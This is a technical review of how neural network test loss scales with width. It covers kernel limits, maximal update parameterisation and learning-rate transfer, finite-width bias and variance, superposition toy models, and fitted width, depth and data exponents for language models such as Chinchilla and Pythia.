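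More data reduces kernels' disadvantage relative to finite networks but does not remove it. Adlam and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images (data augmentation) and reached an error of 8.8% with a Myrtle kernel, then a record for a pure kernel method. A finite Myrtle network trained with augmentation had an error of 4.0%. On new CIFAR-5M images, a Myrtle kernel fitted to 1.6 million examples had an error of 10.5%, against 10.6% for a ResNet-18 in an earlier study. This comparison does not show that the kernel matches its own finite network, because the ResNet-18 has a different architecture, but it suggests that the choice of architecture can matter as much as whether the network learns features.

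### When extra width raises the error

Vyas and colleagues used NTK scaling, under which a network's error must approach that of the infinite-width kernel as the network widens. With 4,000 training images of dogs and horses, the networks' misclassification rate first fell with width, reached a minimum below the kernel's error, and then began to rise towards it. The error of regression with the untrained network's kernel approached the same limit from above. The rise in the networks' error was clearer on the house numbers, where training on only 1,000 images made it practical to test widths up to 4,096.

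The likely cause of the rise in test error is the gradual loss of feature learning as the network widens. Double descent explains neither this rise nor the intermediate best width that Lee and colleagues found under the same scaling, because all the networks could fit their training data.

An inverse power law could still describe such a curve at large widths, but the constant c would be negative because the error rises towards the plateau as the width grows. A sweep of widths ending near the minimum would look like an ordinary approach to a plateau. A fit would then place the plateau too low, and the exponent would describe the approach to a limit that the network does not have. Measuring the infinite-width error separately, as both these studies did, guards against this mistake. So does holding the amount of feature learning fixed, as Geiger and colleagues did.

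The size of the training set affects how much of the curve a researcher can see. Vyas and colleagues note that lazy theory applies when the width is much greater than the training-set size D, whereas nearly all practical networks are much narrower than D, even if they are wide enough to fit their training data. Even at 1,024 channels, the dog–horse network's exponent in D was much closer to the 64-channel network's than to the infinite-width kernel's. The infinite-width lazy plateau may therefore be a poor guide to the errors measured in image networks of ordinary size.

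## Width comparisons in single-pass training on large datasets

Many large networks, especially language models, see most of their training examples only once. Such a network has no fixed set of examples to fit exactly, so there is no interpolation threshold and no peak in error near it. The loss on each new batch, measured before the network learns from that batch, also estimates test error. Because every step uses fresh examples, the training-set size D is proportional to the number of training steps. The plateau is then the loss that an infinitely wide network would reach after the same number of steps, and the gap is the additional loss of a network of width w.

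### Changing the width and nothing else

A learning rate that suits one width may not suit another. With Adam, each training step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. In a network of width w, a hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of w inputs. The changes to its weights tend to push this sum in the same direction, so one step changes it by about w times the learning rate. At the same learning rate, a step therefore changes the sum about 32 times as much at width 4,096 as at width 128.

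The maximal update parameterisation (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021, is a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. Under µP, neurons' outputs and the amount they change in each training step are about the same size at every width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares µP with a standard scaling for transformers trained with a version of Adam.

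| Setting | Standard scaling | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden layers | shrinks as 1/w | shrinks as 1/w |
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | shrinks as 1/w | constant |
| Learning rate of normalisation layers | shrinks as 1/w | constant |
| Initial variance of output weights | shrinks as 1/w | shrinks as 1/w² |
| Divisor of attention scores | square root of head width | head width |

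The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token rather than summing over w inputs, so its learning rate does not need to shrink as w grows. Kalra and Barkeshli trained language models with all 16 combinations of the four differences and found that the embedding layer's learning rate accounted for most of µP's advantage.

The choice of scaling matters only when comparing networks of different widths. As *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out, the constants can always be chosen so that two scalings agree at one width. Across widths, a poor choice can ruin the comparison. In a 2023 study of feature-learning networks, Vyas and colleagues trained transformers of several widths with standard scaling and a single learning rate. The widest barely learned because the rate was too high for them, so a plot of loss against width would suggest that width is harmful.

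Tuning the learning rate separately at each width solves only part of the problem, because wide networks can still learn features more slowly. Vyas and colleagues also compared µP with the scaling from NTK theory on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks that were the same under both scalings at a width of 128. Wider networks trained more slowly and performed worse under NTK scaling, but trained slightly faster under µP.

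*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves that, for networks of linear neurons, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant under μP as width grows, but approaches zero under standard scaling. The case of one training example and one step of gradient descent shows why. Let k be the average squared input, y the right answer and L the number of trained layers. At large width, a step with learning rate r changes the output from about zero to about rLky, and the remaining terms vanish in the limit. The best rate makes this output equal to y, so it is 1/(Lk), which does not depend on width. At finite width w, the best rate after one step differs from its limit by about w^(−1/2).

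### Widths at which the loss curves agree

Vyas and colleagues used µP to compare networks of different widths on three datasets. They measured cross-entropy throughout training and looked for the width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincide.

| Data | Network | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet-18 | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavily altered images | about 512 |
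| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

Practical networks often have such widths. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

Besides having similar average loss, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same score to the right answer on individual test images and masked words, and had similar attention patterns. On CIFAR-5m, the batch-to-batch fluctuations in loss also matched across widths early in training. Vyas and colleagues used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. Because this guarantees a difference of zero at the largest width, they also compared each width with the next, and found that these differences shrank too as width increased.

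On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of all widths performed alike at first, then the narrower ones fell behind, starting with the narrowest. The width needed to match wider networks therefore grows with training time. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain this. For a shallow linear network with one training example, the squared error after T steps is proportional to (1 − rk)^(2T), where r is the learning rate and k is here the network's kernel value. Suppose rk is 0.50 at infinite width and 0.49 in a narrow network. The narrow network's error is 4% higher after one step and 49% higher after ten. Enough width makes the difference negligible for any fixed number of steps, but a longer run may need more width.

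Vyas and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to a fixed training time, but practical training runs usually take many more steps than there are neurons per layer. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, found that the weights of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 evolved similarly at widths of 256 and 2,048, as infinite-width theory predicts. But they say the theory predicts better performance than networks achieve when the total amount of data is large compared with the network.

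They also suggest why ImageNet and language need more width. On tasks with few possible answers, training adds a few strong directions to each weight matrix and leaves the rest nearly as random as at the start. With a thousand classes or a vocabulary of tokens, training reshapes the whole matrix.

### Why one wide network beats several narrow ones

To find out why narrow networks perform worse, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks of the same width, trained on data in the same order. The initialisation variance, which averaging removes, shrank roughly as 1/w, as theory predicts. But in the narrower networks, the remaining finite-width bias was much larger, so a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was also larger on harder tasks.

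The small size of the ensembles does not explain the result. For ResNets trained on ImageNet, the loss was nearly the same with three, four or five networks. Going from three networks to five removes another 13% of the original variance, which would have visibly lowered the loss if variance had been a large part of it.

On small datasets, Geiger and colleagues found that ensembles of narrow networks beat much wider single networks. The stopping rule is probably the main reason single-pass results differ. Their networks trained until they fitted the data, which gave slower networks time to catch up, whereas in a single pass every network stops after the same number of examples. If none of the narrow networks learns a pattern in that time, their average also misses it. µP also removes the advantage in feature learning that narrow networks can have under other scalings.

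Vyas and colleagues traced the source of the bias in a simpler setting, using lazy networks that learned a quadratic function of five inputs. The kernel's eigenvalues, averaged over random initializations, hardly changed with width, so the learning speeds were about the same. But in narrower networks, more of the target lay in the patterns the network learns slowly.

Suppose a network learns one part of a target at rate 1 and the rest at rate 0.1, and the squared error from each part shrinks as e^(−2 × rate × time). The slow part is 5% of the target in a wide network and 10% in a narrow one. At time 5, the error from the fast part is almost zero, so the loss is 0.018 for the wide network and 0.037 for the narrow one. The narrow network's loss is twice as high even though both networks have the same two learning rates, and averaging many such networks would not help. Vyas and colleagues found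 a similar but small shift in the final kernels of ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m.

### Finite-width theory for networks that learn features

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the bias and the initialisation variance are both of order 1/w under µP, so their relative size depends on the task and the stage of training. For one training example and lazy training, the variance of the error on that example is proportional to t²e^(−2t)/w, where t is training time in units of the time needed to learn the example. This variance rises until t = 1 and then decays towards zero as the network fits the example, but the variance of the prediction for a new input persists.

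In single-pass training of a two-layer linear network, the variance is of order d/w, where d is the number of inputs and w is the width. Thus d replaces D in the result for a fixed training set, and the leading correction is accurate only when w is much larger than d.

Depth adds to the variance because random deviations in one layer's kernel pass to the next. In a deep linear network, stronger feature learning made these deviations accumulate more and could raise the peak variance of the training error. But it increased the average kernel even more, so the final kernel varied less relative to its size.

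Comparing networks at equal training times can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that wider networks' outputs varied more at a given time because these networks were further along in training. At equal training accuracy, the wider networks' outputs varied less.

### Repeated data and noisy labels

Vyas and colleagues also trained networks with repeated passes over 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. The training loss no longer converged with width, and both the bias and the variance remained visible in the widest networks. However, all these losses were close to zero, and the comparison used a logarithmic scale, which magnifies small differences. On test images, the bias and the variance both approached zero as width grew. Repetition therefore made the networks differ in how closely they fitted the training set but had little effect on their test error.

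Single networks of different widths no longer agreed when some of the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the networks trained repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. The test error went through a double descent as training progressed, and the initialisation variance was much larger than with clean labels. Some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues conjecture that this can happen only when training repeats the data. That fits the small-dataset experiments, where ensembles did well and training also repeated the data.

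For another type of convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, the loss curves agreed across widths at first but separated sharply after about five passes through the data, once the networks had started to overfit.

### What learning-rate transfer reveals about the loss gap

Because µP keeps the best learning rate fairly stable, engineers can tune a small network and use the same rate for a large one. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when this saves computation. Suppose the gap between the best loss at width w and its plateau shrinks as w^(−a), and the gap between the best learning rate and its infinite-width value shrinks as w^(−b). (These exponents are unrelated to the spectrum exponents a and b of random-feature theory.)

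Near its minimum, the loss rises as the square of the error in the learning rate. Using a rate tuned at width w therefore raises a much larger network's loss by about w^(−2b). Tuning on a small network is worthwhile if this increase shrinks faster with w than the loss gap does, which requires b > a/2.

For example, suppose a = b = 0.5, one training run takes w² units of computation, and the learning rate is the only setting to tune. If engineers tune at full size, they have to divide their computation between a wider network and more trial runs, and halving the loss gap takes about 23 times as much computation. If they tune on a small network, it takes about 16 times as much. With b = 0.25, tuning on a small network no longer has an advantage.

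Ghosh and colleagues proved that tuning a narrow model and transferring the setting to a wider one has an advantage in random-feature regression, where the setting is the ridge penalty. With the best penalty at each width w, the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit is of order 1/w, and the best penalty converges at least that fast. But µP does not guarantee the same advantage for trained networks. When a two-layer network was trained to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a sphere, the best learning rate converged only about as fast as the square root of the loss gap, so transfer gave no advantage. On another synthetic task, the best learning rate seemed to settle and then jumped at a width of 8,192.

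To explain why transfer works well in practice, Ghosh and colleagues divided the reduction in loss during training into two parts. They first smoothed the path of the weights with a moving average, so that the gradient accurately predicted the change in loss at each step. They then split this change among independent directions in each weight matrix and ranked the directions by their contribution. In small Llama-style language models, the 60 strongest directions per matrix accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions produced most of the benefit of extra width, especially late in training, but had little influence on the best learning rate.

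In these models, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was still essentially optimal at width 2,048, although the loss continued to improve as width increased. A stable optimal learning rate is therefore not evidence that the loss has converged.

The division was less clear with Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over many directions. Only the ten or so strongest directions behaved alike at all widths, and the learning rate from width 128 was no longer good enough for the widest models. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for easy images hardly changed with width, but for the hardest 5% it fell as the networks widened. Learning-rate transfer also seems to weaken over long runs. According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), it works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay.

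### Fitted exponents

For the Llama-style models, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.52. They trained for one pass through Wikitext-103 at five widths from 128 to 2,048, using the best learning rate at each width. They measured the loss on held-out text, so it is a direct measure of test error. For a two-layer network trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at widths from 128 to 8,192, the exponent was about 0.77. Halving the gap would take 3.8 times the width for the Llama-style models and 2.5 times for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with twice the width under a 1/w law.

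Ghosh and colleagues had to infer the plateau from the same fits. With an exponent of 0.52, the gap between the loss and the plateau at width 2,048 is still 24% of the gap at width 128, so the plateau is well below any measured loss. They consider precise measurements infeasible for large models because each width needs its own fine search over learning rates. So they estimated convergence rates for the loss and the tuned learning rate only on synthetic tasks.

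Using the widest network's loss as the plateau would be a poor substitute because it could easily make a slow power law look like a 1/w law. If the true exponent were 0.5, subtracting the loss at width 2,048 from the others would give an apparent exponent of 0.71 between widths 128 and 256 and 1.27 between 512 and 1,024.

Vyas and colleagues fitted power laws that explained more than 99% of the variation in training loss between widths after two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103. They take the good fit as evidence that an infinite-width limit exists, because losses that kept falling with the logarithm of the width would have given an exponent near zero. Their exponents, too, differed from 1, and they conclude that 1/w corrections do not describe these networks late in training. However, a curve with three free constants can fit a few smoothly falling points very well, so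 the fit is weaker evidence for the exact exponents.

The language models' widths were far smaller than their number of training tokens. In random-feature models, this is the resolution-limited regime, so an exponent near 0.5 does not refute the variance-limited law. The measured exponents are consistent with the resolution-limited regime, but a short training run that leaves slow patterns unlearned could also produce them.

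Training each model until its loss stops falling avoids the second possibility. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a width sweep trained this way, using a toy network in superposition, meaning one that represents more features than it has dimensions. At widths from 32 to 512, the final loss fell as an inverse power of width with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. This estimate is precise, but it comes from one choice of synthetic data, so it is weak evidence about the exponent for natural text.

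Kalra and Barkeshli fit the same plateau form but allow for the plateau to differ depending on how the learning rate and initial weights are scaled. A sweep may therefore converge neatly to a loss that is higher than necessary. They also apply the form to sweeps in which the number of training tokens grows with the model. The exponent then combines the benefits of width and data, so it is not comparable with one measured at fixed D.

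## Fits of loss against width in language models

Training large language models at many widths is expensive, so most estimates of their width exponent come from fitting a formula to the losses of published models. This method covers models of up to about 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in controlled sweeps. However, a wider model in the same family is usually deeper as well, and it may have trained on more text or with a different learning rate, so the fit has to separate the effect of width from the effects of these other differences.

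### From parameter counts to widths

Early fits avoided this problem by using only the total parameter count N. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape, meaning its width relative to its depth, had only a minor effect on the loss, as Liu and Gore (2026) recount in *Neural Scaling Universality*. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues published the study behind the language model Chinchilla. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give its formula as

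loss = floor + A/N^p + B/D^q,

where A and B are constants. The loss is the cross-entropy per token, and the floor is the part that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The original study put p at 0.34 and q at 0.28, and a later re-analysis of the same data gave 0.35 and 0.37.

Converting an exponent in N to an exponent in width requires knowing how depth changes with width. If depth stays fixed, N grows as w², so p = 0.34 corresponds to an exponent of 0.68 in width. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as w³, and the same p corresponds to an exponent of 1.02.

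### More features than dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a reason why the width exponent should be 1. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It does this by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition, so reading out one feature also picks up a little of the others.

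They studied the effect in a toy model adapted from one by the AI company Anthropic:

1. Each example is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 2.
2. The model compresses the list into w numbers by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value.
3. To recover a feature, the model measures the overlap between the compressed list and that feature's direction, adds a trained constant, and replaces negative results with zero.
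4. The loss is the squared error of the recovered values, summed over all features.

Liu and colleagues drew new training examples at every step, so data were never scarce. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to zero, which leaves room for the frequent ones. Negative weight decay pushes every direction towards a length of 1, so the model represents all the features at once.

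With weak superposition, the model represents only the w most frequent features, roughly. The loss is then 4/3, the average squared value of an active feature, times the total frequency of the features left out. If the frequency of feature i falls as i^(−a), with a above 1, this total falls as w^(−(a−1)). If the frequencies do not follow a power law, the loss does not either. The calculation is the same as for the unlearned tail in random-feature models, except that a here is one larger than the spectral exponent a used there.

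Under strong superposition, the loss comes from the overlaps, and their size follows from geometry. Take a direction of length 1 and any w perpendicular axes. The squares of its overlaps with the axes add up to 1, so they average 1/w. Two random directions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/w. Training can arrange the directions more evenly, but when n features share w dimensions, the largest squared overlap is always at least

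(n − w)/[w(n − 1)].

For 50,000 features, this limit is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. The interference is squared in the loss, so doubling the width cuts its contribution to the loss by about half.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They made the feature frequencies fall exponentially, as a power law or linearly. With strong superposition, the fitted width exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, respectively. The last two fits excluded the two smallest widths. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. In a separate test, the loss rose in proportion to the number of active features per example, but the exponent did not change.

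### When frequencies fall steeply

The exponent of 1 also has a limit, because only about w²/2 directions can all have the smallest overlaps the geometry allows. Rarer features must be packed closer together, and their overlaps may not shrink as the model widens. The total frequency of the features beyond rank w²/2 falls as w^(−2(a−1)). In experiments with 1,000 features, the measured exponent roughly followed max{1, 2(a − 1)}.

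| Frequency exponent a | Width exponent, weak superposition | Width exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The rule for strong superposition is an observation, and it is slightly odd because it gives the larger of the exponents 1 and 2(a − 1). If the loss were simply a 1/w term plus a w^(−2(a−1)) term, the slower-falling term would dominate at large widths and the exponent would be the smaller of the two. Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are very uneven, training gives the most frequent features extra room, so their part of the loss falls faster than 1/w. They have not solved the model and cannot predict where the change between the two exponents happens. At widths from 50 to 150, enough for all 1,000 features to keep small overlaps, the exponent stayed near 1 for a below 1.5 but fell short of 2(a − 1) for larger a.

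### A different 1/w

The superposition law has the same exponent as the law Geiger and colleagues derived from initialisation variance, but a different cause. Initialisation variance shrinks because a wider network averages over more neurons. Interference between features comes from fitting many directions into few dimensions, so it would remain even if every random start led to the same network.

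The toy model is also resolution-limited, because it has unlimited data but too little width. Bahri and colleagues expect the exponent in that regime to depend on the data, but strong superposition gives an exponent of 1 for a wide range of data. So a measured exponent near 1 is not evidence that a language model is variance-limited.

The two laws differ in other predictions. The gap generally changes with training-set size in a variance-limited network, but depends only on the width and the features in the toy model. The interference should also disappear once there are as many dimensions as features, where the limit above reaches zero, whereas initialisation variance would keep shrinking as 1/w. No current language model is wide enough to test this second difference, because its width would have to match its vocabulary size.

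### Four families of language models

To connect the toy model to real language models, Liu and colleagues examined the language-model head, the last layer. The head has a direction for each token and scores each possible next token by how much its direction overlaps with the network's internal state. They treated tokens as the features and studied four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia.

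Every token had a direction of clearly nonzero length, which indicates strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/w, though the points were too scattered to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent a close to 1, well inside the range where the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1.

That value of a also makes weak superposition an unlikely explanation. With a = 1 and 50,000 tokens, the total frequency of the tokens beyond rank w is proportional to log(50,000/w). Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce that total by only 18%, compared with 50% under a 1/w law.

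The toy model uses squared error and language models train on cross-entropy, but Liu and colleagues argue that the scaling carries over. They assume that the internal state points exactly along the correct token's direction, so the probability of every other token depends on its overlap with that direction. Expanding the loss for small overlaps gives a first-order term and a second-order term. They attribute the first-order term to correlations in the text and treat it as independent of width. The second-order term is proportional to the squared overlaps. The argument covers only errors of representation, because it assumes that the rest of the network makes no errors.

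They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = constant + c/w^(exponent).

The fit had 18 parameters: one c and one exponent shared by all the models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text. It gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent for Chinchilla was not fitted this way but converted from the published exponent in parameter count N, which is 0.35 ± 0.02. Since N grew as w^2.52 in that family, the exponent in width is 0.88 ± 0.06.

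Neither number isolates the effect of width, because the formula has no term for depth and so includes the effect of the extra layers in that of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the contributions of width and depth may be similar in size and shrink at similar rates.

### Separate terms for width and depth

The depth study by Liu and colleagues addresses the problem by giving each quantity its own term:

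loss = floor + c_w/width^(exponent) + c_d/depth^(exponent) + c_D/D^(exponent).

The formula has seven free parameters: three constants, three exponents and the floor. Most families of models vary too little in shape to determine all seven. The exception is the set of about 245 losses that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed from the Chinchilla study, in which width, depth and data vary more independently.

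After leaving out the 40 highest losses, the depth study found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The average error was 0.4%, and it was just as small on losses held out of the fit. The match is this close partly because most of the loss is the floor, which any formula with a free constant can match. The depth exponent is so uncertain because an error of 0.4% is about 0.01 in a loss of 2.5, while the whole depth term is only about 0.1 for a model with 30 layers. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, and that uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the 0.3 from the main fit. The larger uncertainty seems safer to use.

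An exponent of 1 for depth would follow if the layers worked like an ensemble. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running internal state. If every layer makes a similar correction with its own independent error, the combined squared error falls as one over the number of layers, just as averaging several networks reduces variance. Measurements inside Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models are consistent with this. Most middle layers rotated the internal state by similar small angles, the angles shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers, and successive corrections pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

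Experiments with small networks trained to imitate deeper ones support the same conclusion. The depth exponent was close to 1 when the deeper network's layers were independent, but it rose towards 3 after long training when the layers were identical, so that the internal state changed smoothly. The measured value for language models is much closer to 1 than to 3.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trace the depth law to attention. Their small transformers had to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and average those items' labels. With ordinary attention, which can concentrate on a few items, the reducible loss fell as about one over depth for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, extra layers soon stopped helping on this task, and on an easier task the exponent depended on the spectrum. All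 their models were wide enough to represent the inputs, so the experiments do not test the width law.

### The fixed-exponent proposal

Liu and Gore combine these results into a stronger claim. They propose that all current large language models share the same three exponents, and that data and architecture change only the constants:

loss = floor + c_w/width + c_d/depth + c_D/D^(1/3).

The exponent 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, the training signal weakens, and in their account the loss then falls as the −1/3 power of training time. If a model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to D.

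For the Chinchilla data, they estimate a floor of 1.785, with c_w = 381, c_d = 2.98 and c_D = 1,084. The table applies these constants to a model with 1.6 billion parameters and to several larger versions of it, taking the parameter count to be 12 × width² × depth.

| Width | Depth | Parameters | Training tokens | Width term | Depth term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.6 billion | 59 billion | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.278 | 2.34 |
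| 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 59 billion | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.278 | 2.25 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 12.9 billion | 59 billion | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.278 | 2.20 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 12.9 billion | 472 billion | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.139 | 2.06 |
| no limit | 32 | no limit | 59 billion | 0 | 0.093 | 0.278 | 2.16 |

At a fixed shape, a model with eight times the parameters has twice the width and twice the depth, so the width and depth terms both halve. The exponent in the parameter count N is therefore 1/3, close to the 0.34 reported in the Chinchilla study. The last row gives the first model's plateau, which is well above the floor because the depth and data terms remain.

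The formula also implies that, for a given number of parameters, the loss is lowest when the width is c_w/(2c_d) times the depth, or about 64 times for these constants. At that ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. Halving or doubling the ratio with the same number of parameters raises the sum of the two terms by only 5% or 6%, respectively, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw little effect of shape.

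It also reconciles the two Chinchilla estimates of 0.88 and 0.98. The apparent exponent of a sum of power laws is the average of their exponents, weighted by the size of each term. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as w^0.67, so a term proportional to 1/depth falls as w^(−0.67). If the 1/width term is twice as large as the 1/depth term, the apparent exponent is 0.89.

### How firmly the data fix the exponents

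Liu and Gore also fitted the exponents as free parameters. They call the results broadly consistent with the proposal, though Chinchilla's width exponent and Farseer's parameter exponent differ from the proposed values by more than two standard errors.

| Models | Quantity | Proposed exponent | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
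| Chinchilla | data | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | data | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The choice of data points changes the fitted exponents by about as much as these deviations. The depth study used the same Chinchilla losses and got 0.98 for width and 0.30 for data, where Liu and Gore got 0.87 and 0.34. The main difference is that the depth study left out the 40 highest losses, whereas Liu and Gore left out the ten runs with the least training data. Both exclusions are sensible, since barely trained models do not follow the law. But the stated uncertainties are too small because they do not account for this choice. Liu and Gore also chose their cutoff to minimise the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fit, which favours points that agree with the fixed exponents, and then ran the free fit on the same points.

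A narrow range of widths makes the exponent even harder to determine. Suppose the true width term is 0.372 at a width of 1,024 and falls as w^(−0.8). It is then 0.214 at 2,048 and 0.123 at 4,096. If the fitted floor is 0.04 too high, a 1/w curve can match the first and last values exactly and miss the middle one by only 0.008. That is 0.3% of a loss of 2.4, which is less than the average error of the seven-parameter fit. Many data points can average out some of this error, but only if the errors are independent.

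For the Pythia models, Liu and Gore first extrapolated each training curve to estimate the model's loss after unlimited training. They then fitted the width constant, the depth constant and the floor to the six resulting values. So few extrapolated points can show that a 1/w law is possible, but they barely test it against other exponents, and Liu and Gore themselves consider this evidence less conclusive.

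In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the width and depth terms merge into one. A free exponent of 0.30 in parameters corresponds to 0.90 in width or in depth. The data would look the same whether width, depth or both affected the loss. Farseer's large, independently trained set of models therefore supports the exponent for total size, but not an exponent for width alone.

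As a further check, Liu and Gore found the best model size for each amount of computation, and the results match their prediction that the best size grows as the square root of computation. But they located each best size by fitting a curve that already contains the exponent 1/3, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Controlled sweeps are a more direct test, but their results do not clearly agree. Ghosh and colleagues varied only the width of small Llama-style models and fitted an exponent of 0.52. Their models were far smaller than most in the published families, and they too had to infer the plateau.

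### Does superposition cause the width term?

Even a width exponent of exactly 1 would not establish the mechanism. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the measurements concern the language-model head, with tokens standing in for features. The analysis did not measure overlaps in the intermediate layers, which do most of the computation. The geometric argument also assumes that the feature directions spread roughly evenly over the space.

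They think a better test would check whether the amount of interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. One version would compare models of the same width with different amounts of superposition. In the toy model, more superposition meant a lower loss at equal width. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that keep all vectors at the same length might help language models for this reason, but any improvement could also come from other effects of those methods.

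Not all related toy models give a width exponent of 1. The model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* uses random feature directions instead of learning them, and its width exponent was 1.30 in the sweep described earlier. Its loss fell roughly as one over training time during the middle of training, whatever the feature frequencies, which is much faster than the −1/3 power in the fixed-exponent proposal. The model has no softmax, which may explain the difference. Liu and Gore count the model as preliminary evidence that other sets of fixed exponents exist.

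### Exponents from the data

The older and more common view is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, as in the spectral theories of random-feature models. On this view, models trained on computer code and on novels could have different exponents, and researchers would have to work out the best model shape and amount of training data separately for each.

Liu and Gore concede that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which agrees with the early part of training. Later, the loss falls more steeply, with an exponent of around 1/3. They suggest that both accounts are right in different phases. The exponent depends on the data early on, when predictions are spread over many tokens, and on the softmax later, when predictions are sharply peaked.

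For width, the two views differ less than they seem to, because the superposition model also has data-dependent exponents when superposition is weak or frequencies fall steeply. An exponent of 1 therefore still depends on language having a suitable frequency distribution. Token frequencies are suitable, but those of the abstract features inside a language model are unknown. Training models of several widths on texts with altered statistics would distinguish between the views, because only the constants would change under the fixed-exponent proposal.

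### A study that favours wide models

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters and report that, beyond a certain depth, extra layers make the loss worse. They also conclude that as computation C grows, the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth only as C^0.12, whereas under the fixed-exponent proposal width and depth should grow in proportion.

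Fahim and Karim did not measure the two growth rates but derived them from the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues published for parameters and data. The derivation does not work, because the loss it minimises depends on width and depth only through the total parameter count, so no shape is better than another of the same size. Their final expressions, evaluated with the constants they quote, give 0.28 for both width and depth. Their own fit also provides little information about the effect of size, since the 95% interval for the parameter exponent runs from −0.21 to 0.65.

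At the largest scale, a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a measured loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298. The fixed-exponent formula with the Chinchilla constants predicts almost no difference between them. But every model used the same peak learning rate and a single random seed. Deep, narrow models may need a different learning rate from shallow, wide ones, so the gap may reflect tuning rather than shape.

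Their smaller models also allow a rough check of the 1/w law at fixed depth. If the law holds, the drop in loss between two widths divided by the change in 1/w should be constant. At 16 layers, the widths 256, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 had losses of 3.929, 3.435, 3.128 and 3.049, which gives reasonably steady values of about 253, 314 and 243. At eight layers the values are 254, 140 and 940, and at two layers the widest model did slightly worse than the next widest. The runs are too irregular to support or refute any exponent.

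### Forecasting from the fits

If the fixed exponents are right, halving the part of the loss that comes from model size takes eight times the parameters, and halving the part that comes from data takes eight times the tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes 64 times the computation, as in the first and fourth rows of the table above.

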